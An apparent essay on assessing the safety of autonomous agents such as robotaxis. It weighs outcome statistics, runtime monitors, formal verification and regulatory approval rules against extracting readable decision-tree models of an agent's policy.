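
### What a reader could foresee

Suppose the testers have an accurate statement of car B's rule, "brake when the obstacle is within 2v metres". An engineer who knows that stopping distance grows with the square of speed can solve $v + v^2/10 > 2v$ and find that the car is unsafe at any speed above 10 metres per second, without having to run it at 20. The pneumonia case is a real example. Doctors could see that the asthma rule was wrong because they knew what asthma does to the lungs, even though no test score had shown the error.

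In both examples, a reader has to know what the rule should have been to see the problem. "Run to the right" would look harmless to someone who had seen only CoinRun's training levels, and it takes some imagination to ask what would happen if the coin were somewhere else.

Premise 3 is true only if "faithful" means faithful in the situations nobody has tested. An analyst who has only recordings of car B from the test track might fit car A's rule to them with 100% fidelity. The resulting model would be readable and reassuring, but it would not show that car B will hit something in a situation outside the tests. A model fitted to behaviour in one set of situations can be wrong about others for the same reason that tests can. If "faithful" does cover untested situations, premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but premise 4 becomes harder to defend because such a model is much harder to obtain.

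A model can be useful even if we doubt its accuracy. An engineer who reads "brake at 20 metres when travelling at 10 metres per second" will want to know how the distance changes with speed, and she can find out with a single run at 20 metres per second. Without the model, she might have kept moving the obstacle instead of changing the speed.

The maze experiment gives some support to each side. Déletang and colleagues treated their agents as black boxes and intervened on them without extracting a readable policy, so a critic could fairly say that better tests found the flaw. But the researchers had to suspect the floor before they could test for it. They also note that moving the pill reveals only that something is wrong, and that working out which other feature the agent relies on can be much harder. That search is short in a maze with one odd feature, but would be much longer on a street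 with thousands.

There is little systematic evidence for premise 3. Barez and colleagues say many researchers assume that understanding how a model works makes it safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested". They are mainly concerned with white-box methods, but it would be surprising if the evidence were better for models built from behaviour alone. A sound mechanism and a few striking cases make the premise plausible, but they don't show how often inspection would catch a flaw that good testing misses.

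### When outcomes are evidence enough

Doctors have long used treatments without understanding how they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew its mechanism, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors trusted these drugs because of their effects on patients. London adds that plausible theories about mechanism have misled doctors, and he would rather have careful evidence that a medical AI system is accurate than an explanation of how it reaches its answers.

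Self-driving cars now have outcome evidence on a comparable scale. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. For crashes causing any injury, the figures are 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%.

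There were few enough serious crashes for chance to matter. The published percentages correspond to about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. But even if we allow for chance in the same way as before, three crashes in that distance rule out a true rate above about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. We can calculate this limit without reading the car's decision rules.

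These are the company's own calculations, though it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles covered by Waymo's cars up to the end of 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 crashes remained after the researchers excluded duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

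Even with these concerns, it would be unreasonable to treat Waymo's cars as unsafe until somebody can read their policy. If Waymo's comparison is right, delaying their use for an inspection would lead to about 310 more crashes with injuries for every 100 million miles that people drive themselves instead. An inspection would have to prevent a good deal of harm to justify that delay.

A better reply is that outcome evidence this good is available only in favourable conditions. The first gap is in evidence about fatal crashes, where Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It reports these crashes together with serious injuries. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and uses a national average death rate that doesn't describe the streets where Waymo operates.

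Unlike a drug, driving software also changes from one year to the next. Waymo's figures pool many versions of its software because each version alone has too few miles. As Barez and colleagues point out, once a model has been updated, earlier test results describe a system that is no longer running. How much this matters depends on the size of the fleet and the rarity of the harm. It would take about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show from scratch that a new version causes fewer of them than human drivers do. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could do this in weeks, but it could not realistically do the same for deaths before the next update. In practice, an update probably leaves most of the policy unchanged and most of the old evidence probably still applies, but we can't tell how much without knowing what changed.

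Good results in one place may also not carry over to another. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the company had just started and the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin, over 21 million miles, show 84% fewer crashes with injuries, so the early result was most likely noise or an initial problem that went away with more driving. But that driving took place on public roads with passengers aboard. None of the cities in the comparison gets appreciable snow, and the figures leave out freeways, so they provide little evidence about safety on a Minnesota freeway in winter. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

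Averages can also hide specific risks. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that people reasonably care about risk "hot-spots" as well as the net failure rate, for example when a system shifts risk from one group of people to another or drives negligently in a particular way. A fleet could halve total deaths and still be more dangerous near schools than human drivers are.

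The most important limit is that all of Waymo's evidence comes from cars that were already carrying passengers, so it can't have been the reason for letting the first ones do so. Waymo calls the crash data retrospective and says it decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Supervised driving provides some evidence before then, since a trained operator can take over before a crash and engineers can work out afterwards what the car would have done. Supervision provides less evidence about a reactor controller, of which there may be only one copy, or about any agent whose worst failure is both rare and enormous.

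Drug trials have the same weakness, which may be why the comparison with medicine is weaker than it first appears. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none dies from it, the bound from failure-free testing rules out only death rates above one in a thousand. Doctors learn about rarer harms from patients who take the drug after approval.

Evidence about outcomes also depends on someone collecting the data. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate crash rates because neither company had published its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

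The objection therefore holds for an agent with a long record, a stable policy, familiar surroundings and failures common enough to count. A readable model of such an agent would be useful but perhaps not essential. The case for inspection is much stronger when any of these conditions is missing, and all of them are missing on the first day of deployment.

### Monitors and proofs

There are also ways to make an agent safer before deployment without reading its policy. A *runtime monitor* is a separate program, usually a simple one, that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that break a stated condition. For car B, the monitor could continuously calculate $v + v^2/10$ and apply the brakes as soon as an obstacle came within that distance. At 20 metres per second, the brakes would come on at 60 metres, and the flaw in the car's own rule would do no harm, even if nobody knew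 about it.

The monitor is reliable only when its assumptions hold. On ice the car slows by much less than 5 metres per second every second, so both the car's calculations and the monitor's will be wrong. The method also needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking usually works for a car in town, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Even with a fallback, some accidents still happen, as they did when Le Large and colleagues put readable checks around their planners.

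An agent's error rate and its monitor's miss rate can be multiplied to estimate the accident rate only if the two fail independently. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake once in a million decisions and the monitor misses one mistake in a million, multiplying gives one accident in a trillion decisions. Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for a related design, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

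Testing for independence at this level would take as long as testing for the failures themselves. Where researchers have been able to test the assumption of independence, they have found evidence against it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If a monitor and an agent get their distances from the same camera, a camera fault could make both fail at once.

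In *formal verification*, a more ambitious method, the analyst writes down a property, such as "for every speed up to 20 metres per second, the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within its stopping distance". A program then either proves that the property holds for every input in the range or finds a case where it fails. For car B it would soon find one, such as when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. A proof covers every input in the range, so the 3/n bound no longer matters there.

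Neural networks make this difficult but not impossible. In many networks, each unit either passes on its total (it is "on") or, if the total is negative, outputs zero (it is "off"). Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) how to rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. They proved several properties of networks of that size that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and later tools handle larger networks. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so some cases will probably remain impractical to check.

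Verification of this kind needs the network's weights, which most outsiders don't have. It also needs a property that somebody can write down in terms of the network's inputs. This is easy when the inputs are quantities such as speed and distance. For a car that steers by camera, somebody would have to specify which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that down, which is why a network is trained to recognise pedestrians in the first place.

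Monitors and proofs also protect only against the hazards somebody thought to specify. Nobody working on the pneumonia models would have thought to forbid the system from treating asthma as a sign of lower risk, and the researchers found that rule because it was in a form they could read.

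## What approval rules ask for before deployment

None of the rules discussed here requires a developer to supply a readable, faithful model of how an agent decides before it is approved, though regulators who fully accepted the argument for inspection would require one. A regulator can demand evidence about an agent's mechanism, such as car B's rule of braking within 2v metres, or about its behaviour on a test track or in traffic. It can also examine the developer's process, for example whether engineers searched for hazards systematically and retested the software after each change. Most rules combine behaviour with process. Where they cover mechanism, they usually require a description of the design, which is much less than an account of the policy.

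### The European regulation on driverless vehicles

A manufacturer needs *type approval* to sell a new model of car in the EU. A national authority assesses the model once, and its decision covers every vehicle built to the same design. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended this procedure to driverless vehicles. It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two points, and cars that park themselves. An amendment in March 2026 removed the limit on how many self-parking vehicles a company could get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

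In the preamble, the Commission says that manufacturers must supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because driving systems are so complex. This comes close to accepting that an agent will meet situations its tests did not cover. But the definition of "unreasonable risk" concerns only outcomes. A risk is unreasonable if the overall danger to occupants and other road users is greater than with a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work in comparable conditions. A system that nobody could explain would count as free of unreasonable risk if it crashed rarely enough. Because the definition refers to overall risk, a shuttle that was safer than human drivers for its passengers but more dangerous for cyclists might also count. Koopman worries about this kind of risk hot-spot.

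The tests are based on *scenarios*, or sequences of situations, and the regulation distinguishes three types. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, critical scenarios include rare events and difficult conditions such as low sun blinding a camera, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. The manufacturer must explain how it selected the scenarios.

The regulation also requires some information about how the system works. An applicant must submit an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram, and a general explanation of how the design copes with faults. A block diagram might show that a perception module feeds a planner, which feeds a brake controller, but it would look the same for car A and car B, which differ by one formula inside the planner. Another entry on the form is "Means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", where ADS stands for automated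 driving system. A readable decision rule would fit that wording, but a company with a learned planner could probably answer by describing how it trained the network.

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) studies how the regulation handles systems whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory. He identifies three changes from older vehicle rules. Regulators limit where and when the system may drive, test the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of individual components, and move part of the testing onto public roads, where monitoring continues after approval.

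Limiting the conditions in which a car may drive can prevent harm from a fault that nobody has found. The regulation calls the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*. If an authority approved car B only for roads where it never exceeds 10 metres per second, the car's faulty rule would do no harm, even if nobody had read the rule. The authority would still have to choose the right limit, because restricting car B to daylight or to a particular town would not help if the car could still use fast roads.

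Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty about these systems. Regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles are on the market, which makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment. This description seems fair, but it is only partly convincing as a criticism, because some failures are too rare to appear before deployment under any approval procedure. Still, unlike a patient who agrees to take a new drug, a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless shuttle has not agreed to be involved.

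### The global rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum voted twice on identical requirements because two treaties cover different groups of countries. Under a 1958 treaty with 62 parties, a company that builds an approved vehicle in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are outside that treaty and voted under a 1998 treaty, which does not oblige countries to recognise one another's approvals.

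The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, should take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that it would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties, or at least 13 countries, objected within six months. The 1998 version does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into its own law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each country may incorporate all or part of it, and a country that cannot incorporate it must give the reason.

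Under both versions, the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the rules set no fixed test procedures for showing this. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers define the careful driver using a model of a reference driver, a description of careful behaviour, data on real drivers or a combination, with no method presumed better than the others.

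The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose an obstacle appears 65 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. A reference driver who reacts in one second needs 20 + 40 = 60 metres and stops in time. One who reacts in a second and a half needs 70 metres and hits the obstacle. An automated car that also hits it has done worse than the first driver, but perhaps no worse than the second. The guidance would require the company to explain its choice, so an assessor could object to it.

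The rest of the framework mainly requires evidence about process and behaviour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties. A manufacturer must run an audited *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its test environments are credible. After deployment, it must monitor and report on the system's performance. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

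These duties might not catch Car B's flaw before deployment. An auditor would check whether the engineers had a procedure for finding speed-related hazards, but the engineers could follow a good procedure and still miss this one. A scenario test at 15 metres per second would reveal the flaw immediately. If nobody ran that test, monitoring would reveal the flaw after a crash, and the recorded data, though only passive observations, would help investigators work out what had happened.

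Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Another amendment concerns how the system responds to failures, including through backup components and different kinds of system. A description of these responses is useful to an assessor, but it would not establish that the main system and its backup fail independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli found very hard to test.

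A safety case brings all this material together, like the ones Waymo uses to decide on its releases. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This flexibility leaves room for inspectable models. A company could support a claim that its car always brakes within its stopping distance with a formal proof, a readable model of the planner and evidence that the model matches the planner, or a large number of simulated drives. An assessor might well find the readable model more persuasive than the simulated drives, but the company doesn't have to produce one.

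The tests also depend on someone listing the right situations, because a car that has never been tested with a deer in the road may respond unpredictably when it meets one. In May 2026 an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road users" should include animals. Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. They agreed to consider the proposal further.

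A separate UN group working on artificial intelligence in vehicles generally is still compiling definitions and examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group plans to submit a reference document in June 2027. At an earlier session of the UN working party on automated vehicles, a French expert called transparency the basis of trust in AI and said it was important to be able to check that such systems function well. Regulators could therefore still add stronger requirements about how the systems work internally.

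### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Even behavioural evidence is of limited use to people who cannot see it. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system that requires constant human attention. It therefore falls outside both the EU regulation on driverless vehicles and the new UN rules. Other rules, including UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), cover driver assistance.

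RDW has since argued for the system's adoption across the EU, but will not tell the public how it evaluated the software or why it judged it safe. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW told Reuters these details were Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails Reuters obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had pressed RDW for confidentiality since late 2024. Reuters had also reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW said it had not relied on those figures and had done "extensive testing" of its own on tracks and public roads, but did not say how it measured performance or safety.

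The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on one national decision. Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*, reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. That objection required no access to the software's internals, since a speedometer shows when a car is speeding. Predicting when the software will speed is harder, and would take either many drives or some knowledge of its policy.

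The case for secrecy is stronger for Tesla's network weights and source code, which would be valuable to a competitor, than for RDW's test results. A list of the situations RDW tested, with the number of runs and driver interventions, would disclose much less about how the software works. An authority might reasonably withhold some scenarios so that companies could not tune their software to pass them, but RDW did not give that reason.

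ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* proposes an EU agency that would collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings. This would give outsiders a much better record of behaviour, but they would still have to infer the system's policy from that record, or borrow a car and test it themselves.

### High-risk AI, aircraft, medical devices and weapons

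Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to make a *high-risk* system, such as one that sorts job applications or helps control an electricity supply, transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Developers could probably meet these requirements with clear instructions and explanations of individual outputs, without a model of the system's whole policy. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, they assess their own compliance.

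The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own legislation, although new rules for those products must take the Act's requirements into account. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

European aviation guidance gives more attention to mechanism. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability in terms of understandable and reliable information about how a system produces its results. It treats the needs of a pilot during a flight separately from those of engineers and accident investigators. A developer would present such explanations alongside evidence about training data, testing and hazards. But the paper is not law, and it deals with systems that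 assist people or work with them. It leaves more autonomous systems, where a person is least able to step in, for later.

The US Food and Drug Administration puts more weight on measured performance, much as London recommends for medical AI. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, and to test how well the device works for different groups of patients. The transparency principles it issued with its British and Canadian counterparts in 2024 call for communicating a model's logic only "when available", so a manufacturer whose model has no readable logic can still seek approval. The agency also lets manufacturers submit planned software changes in advance, with the tests each change must pass. This partly addresses the problem that evidence gathered before an update may not apply afterwards.

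The January 2023 revision of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and further testing after software changes. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and commanders must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Commanders need some idea of what a weapon will do to judge an attack well, but under the directive they can base that judgement on test results, training and clear operating procedures, without an inspection of the weapon's policy.

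## Copying an agent's policy into a decision tree

If the developer doesn't provide a readable model, an outsider can record what the agent does and fit a decision tree to the recordings. Each node in the tree holds a yes-or-no question, such as "is the next junction less than 12 metres away?", and each leaf gives an action.

### Searching for the features and the rule together

The method of Bewley and colleagues is called *interpretable imitation learning*. From a passive spectator's record, it searches for stand-ins, φ′ and π′, for the agent's state representation φ and its policy π, which it assumes to be deterministic. Together, the stand-ins should reproduce the recorded actions as closely as possible:

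$\min_{\phi' \in \Phi,\ \pi' \in \Pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi'(\phi'(s_t)),\, a_t\big)$

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting one action when the agent took another. Φ and Π contain only representations and rules that a person can understand. Without that restriction, the best answer might well be another neural network.

The search for rules and the search for features depend on each other. A rule cannot use "which vehicle is closer to the junction" unless the representation includes that feature, and nobody knows whether a feature is useful until it has been tried in a rule. Bewley and colleagues address this by generating many readable features and letting the tree-growing algorithm choose among them.

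The features are built from eight operations. Four find the next junction ahead, the next vehicle ahead, the next vehicle behind, and the other arm of a junction. Two look up a position or a speed, one measures the separation between two positions, and one subtracts one speed or separation from another.

The output of one operation can be the input to the next. Starting from a vehicle, the method can find in turn the next junction, its other arm, the vehicle approaching along that arm, that vehicle's position, and its distance from the junction. Subtracting this from the first vehicle's own distance shows which is closer. This chain has six operations, the maximum Bewley and colleagues allowed, and with this limit the method produces 308 features. A person can work out what any feature means by retracing its chain, but someone who understood traffic had to choose the operations.

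### Growing the tree and cutting it back

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the operations and the maximum length of a chain, which together determine the list of features.
2. Calculate every feature for every recorded state, and store the values with the action the agent took.
3. Grow a tree on these examples until each leaf contains examples of only one action.
4. Prune the tree bit by bit until only its root is left, and keep every version along the way.
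5. Pick one version as π′. The features that appear in it make up φ′.

Step 3 uses a slightly modified version of CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. At each node, CART tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It measures how mixed the actions at a node n are by the node's *impurity*:

$I(n) = \sum_{a}\sum_{a'} P_n(a)\,P_n(a')\,\ell(a,a')$

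where P_n(a) is the share of examples at the node with action a. This is the average penalty for picking two of the examples at random and using the action in one to predict the action in the other.

Suppose the vehicle accelerated (+1) in half of the examples at a node, held its speed (0) in 30% and braked (−1) in 20%. Bewley and colleagues use the absolute difference between two actions as the penalty, so confusing braking with acceleration costs 2 and the other mistakes cost 1. Each pair of different actions can occur in two orders, which gives

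$I = 2\,(0.5 \times 0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 1) = 0.82$

The more usual *Gini impurity* charges 1 for every mistake, and comes to 0.62 for the same node.

The penalty can change which question CART chooses. For example, CART might have only two questions available at this node. One separates the braking examples from all the others and leaves an average impurity of 0.375 under either penalty. The other separates the examples of holding speed and leaves 0.571 with absolute differences but only 0.286 with Gini. CART would therefore separate out braking if it used absolute differences, but with Gini it would separate out holding speed and leave braking and acceleration mixed together, which is the worst confusion for a model of a driver.

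A tree grown until every leaf is pure will fit chance patterns in the recordings as well as the agent's policy. *Minimal cost-complexity pruning* first removes the branch that contributes least accuracy for its size. If a branch with four leaves prevents six errors, replacing it with a single leaf removes three leaves and adds six errors, or two per leaf removed. A branch whose replacement adds only one error per leaf removed would be pruned before it. Repeating this produces a series of ever smaller trees, and a person can decide how much accuracy to give up for a tree that is easier to read.

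### The traffic experiment

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on two hand-written policies for their traffic simulator. One is the six-feature policy with 39 endpoints, which a tree can in principle copy exactly. The other takes more of the nearby vehicles into account and includes a *proportional controller*, which makes corrections proportional to the error. No finite tree can copy this policy exactly. They ran 11 vehicles on each of five tracks and had 125,000 examples after balancing the number for each action.

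Even the smallest trees predicted more than 90% of actions correctly on new data, and the next smallest predicted more than 95%. For the policy with the controller, accuracy levelled off at around 97.5%. Unless they were heavily pruned, trees built by searching through 308 features stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy of a tree given the right six from the start.

They then let the trees drive in 100 runs of up to 1,000 steps and counted collisions and stalls as failures. All but the most heavily pruned trees averaged one or two failures when copying the six-feature policy, and three or four when copying the one with the controller. Medium-sized trees did better than the largest, possibly because a tree with fewer leaves changes its acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly.

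Two changes to the set-up made the trees perform badly. When the researchers replaced the 308 features with the distance, angle, velocity and heading of nearby vehicles, which left out junctions, the trees became less accurate and could no longer drive acceptably. When they trained a tree only on the smallest track, it did badly on the others. A tree trained only on the largest track still predicted actions well elsewhere, so the smallest track probably never produced some important arrangements of vehicles. A spectator who records only quiet traffic might miss such arrangements without realising it.

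These results are promising, but the test favoured the method, because people who write driving rules by hand tend to use features that have names. Bewley and colleagues also chose the eight operations so that the 308 features would include the six they had used themselves. A network trained by trial and error may respond to a combination of measurements that nobody would think to list.

The spectator also saw the full state at every step, and the method assumes that the agent's action depends only on that state. A tree fitted this way would sometimes mispredict a car that remembers a pedestrian now hidden behind a van.

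### Why copying errors compound

If a wrong action takes the decision tree into a state the agent never visited, the tree has no examples of what to do there and is more likely to make another mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how much a copy's mistakes can compound. Suppose the copy chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step, in states that the original agent visits. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the copy would make about Tε of them in T steps. Because a mistake can affect later steps, the expected number can be as high as T²ε.

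The square arises when no mistake can be undone and every action after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that the copy has gone wrong by step t is then $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and summing this over all steps gives the expected number of wrong actions. With ε = 0.001, a run of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong actions, where independent mistakes would give 0.1. A run of 1,000 steps contains about 368, where independent mistakes would give 1. Mistakes in driving are usually easier to recover from, since a car that brakes slightly late can often brake harder and carry on.

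Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It fits a first copy to recordings of the agent, runs the copy and records the states it reaches. It then queries the original agent for the action it would have taken in each of those states, adds the answers to the data and fits a new copy. After several rounds, the data include examples of how to recover from the copy's mistakes. If recovery is possible within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T rather than its square. An observer who has only recordings cannot use DAgger, because it requires querying the agent.

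*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, the loss from copying a policy grows quadratically with the length of the run, even if the learner can query the agent. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner using only recordings can copy a deterministic policy with a loss that grows only in proportion to the length of the run, if it is trained with a suitable penalty for wrong predictions. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copies relatively worse. Its main results assume that the policy is in the set of models under consideration, which is usually not the case when the agent is a neural network and the models are small trees.

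Copying is riskier for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. That theorem covers smooth copies, so it doesn't directly apply to a tree, whose output jumps at each threshold. For systems that don't settle by themselves, they prove that no method can rule out exponential growth using recordings alone. They also show that recordings with enough variety can prevent the problem, which is another reason to prefer the large track to the small one.

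Compounding errors don't matter if an inspector only wants to predict what the agent would do in one situation similar to those in the recordings. They do matter if she wants to know whether the agent will hit anything in the next minute. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, the tree has to get through 600 steps without drifting away from what the agent would do. For that question, it would be better to run the agent itself in a simulator, if she has one, and use the tree to understand what it did.

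### VIPER and the states that matter most

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, also takes into account that some mistakes matter more than others. It uses the agent's *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy after that. The weight of a state is the gap between what the agent's own policy would earn and what the worst action would earn:

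$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$

where V(s) is the estimated return from following the policy from the start. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a busy junction, where braking leads to a return of 10 and accelerating to −90. The weight is 100. On an empty road, where the policy earns 10 and the worst action 9, the weight is 1. In each round, VIPER lets the current tree act, gets the agent's action for every state the tree reaches, draws a new sample in which heavier states appear more often, and fits the next tree to that sample with CART. At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

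The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. On a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, but that tree had 9,757 nodes, which makes it impractical to read. VIPER's trees are also not the smallest possible for a given level of performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) states that they perform poorly when no tree approximates the agent well.

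Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, and one of their checks shows the danger of inspecting a copy. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position from which it could lose. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. The researchers added a node to the tree, or alternatively made the paddle longer, and proved that the repaired controller never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, so an inspector who read only the tree would have blamed the network for a mistake that the copying had introduced. The inspector could just as well have missed flaws in the network that the tree lacked, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether there were any.

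VIPER is also designed for performance more than fidelity. A tree with one question and two leaves scored perfectly at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The network almost certainly follows a more complicated rule, so we learn more from the tree about how easy the task is than about how the network does it. That suited Bastani and colleagues, who meant the tree to replace the network.

VIPER needs more than an agent's behaviour, because it uses Q-values, which the agent's actions do not reveal. When a network has no Q-function, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. An outsider could estimate those probabilities by showing the agent the same state many times, but only if the agent samples its actions from them. Most owners would have a deployed agent always take the most likely action.

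### Adding consequences to the tree

TripleTree, the method of Bewley and Lawry, scores each possible question by how much it reduces the variation in the three things that a leaf predicts, which are the action, the future reward and the change in state:

$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D}$

Q_A, Q_V and Q_D are the reductions in variation for actions, future rewards (values) and state changes. Dividing them by I_A, I_V and I_D, the variation before any split, puts them on the same scale. The user sets the weights θ. With θ = (1, 0, 0), the result is an ordinary tree for predicting actions. On a simple straight-road driving task, trees with equal weights eventually predicted actions and state changes about as well as trees built to predict only one of them, but predicted values noticeably less well.

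Once the tree is complete, the algorithm counts how often the agent moves from each leaf to each of the others. If 80 of 100 visits to a leaf end with a move to one neighbour, the probability of that move is 0.8. A program can use these figures to find the most likely route between two kinds of situation, or to report that the recordings contain no such route.

The tree can also explain single decisions. On the straight road, the explanation for one action is that the vehicle's position was between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed between 0.021 and 0.045. According to the tree, the vehicle would have accelerated the other way if its speed had been at least 0.045. The explanation for a change of action is the threshold that the vehicle crossed between one step and the next.

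TripleTree's hardest test, unlike the traffic experiment, used a learned policy. This was a neural network that controlled a simulated lunar lander and had the highest score in a public collection of policies. From 100,000 observations, Bewley and Lawry grew a tree with 450 leaves. The tree showed that the policy treated left and right differently, although the task is symmetrical. When the lander approached from the right, it took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. When it was tilted to the right, it tended to overshoot as it straightened up, which is a common sign of a badly tuned controller.

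The researchers found this flaw in a high-scoring agent without looking at its weights. Plotting the landings might have revealed it too, so the result doesn't prove that the tree was necessary. The tree's predictions were also far from perfect on this task, particularly for changes in state.

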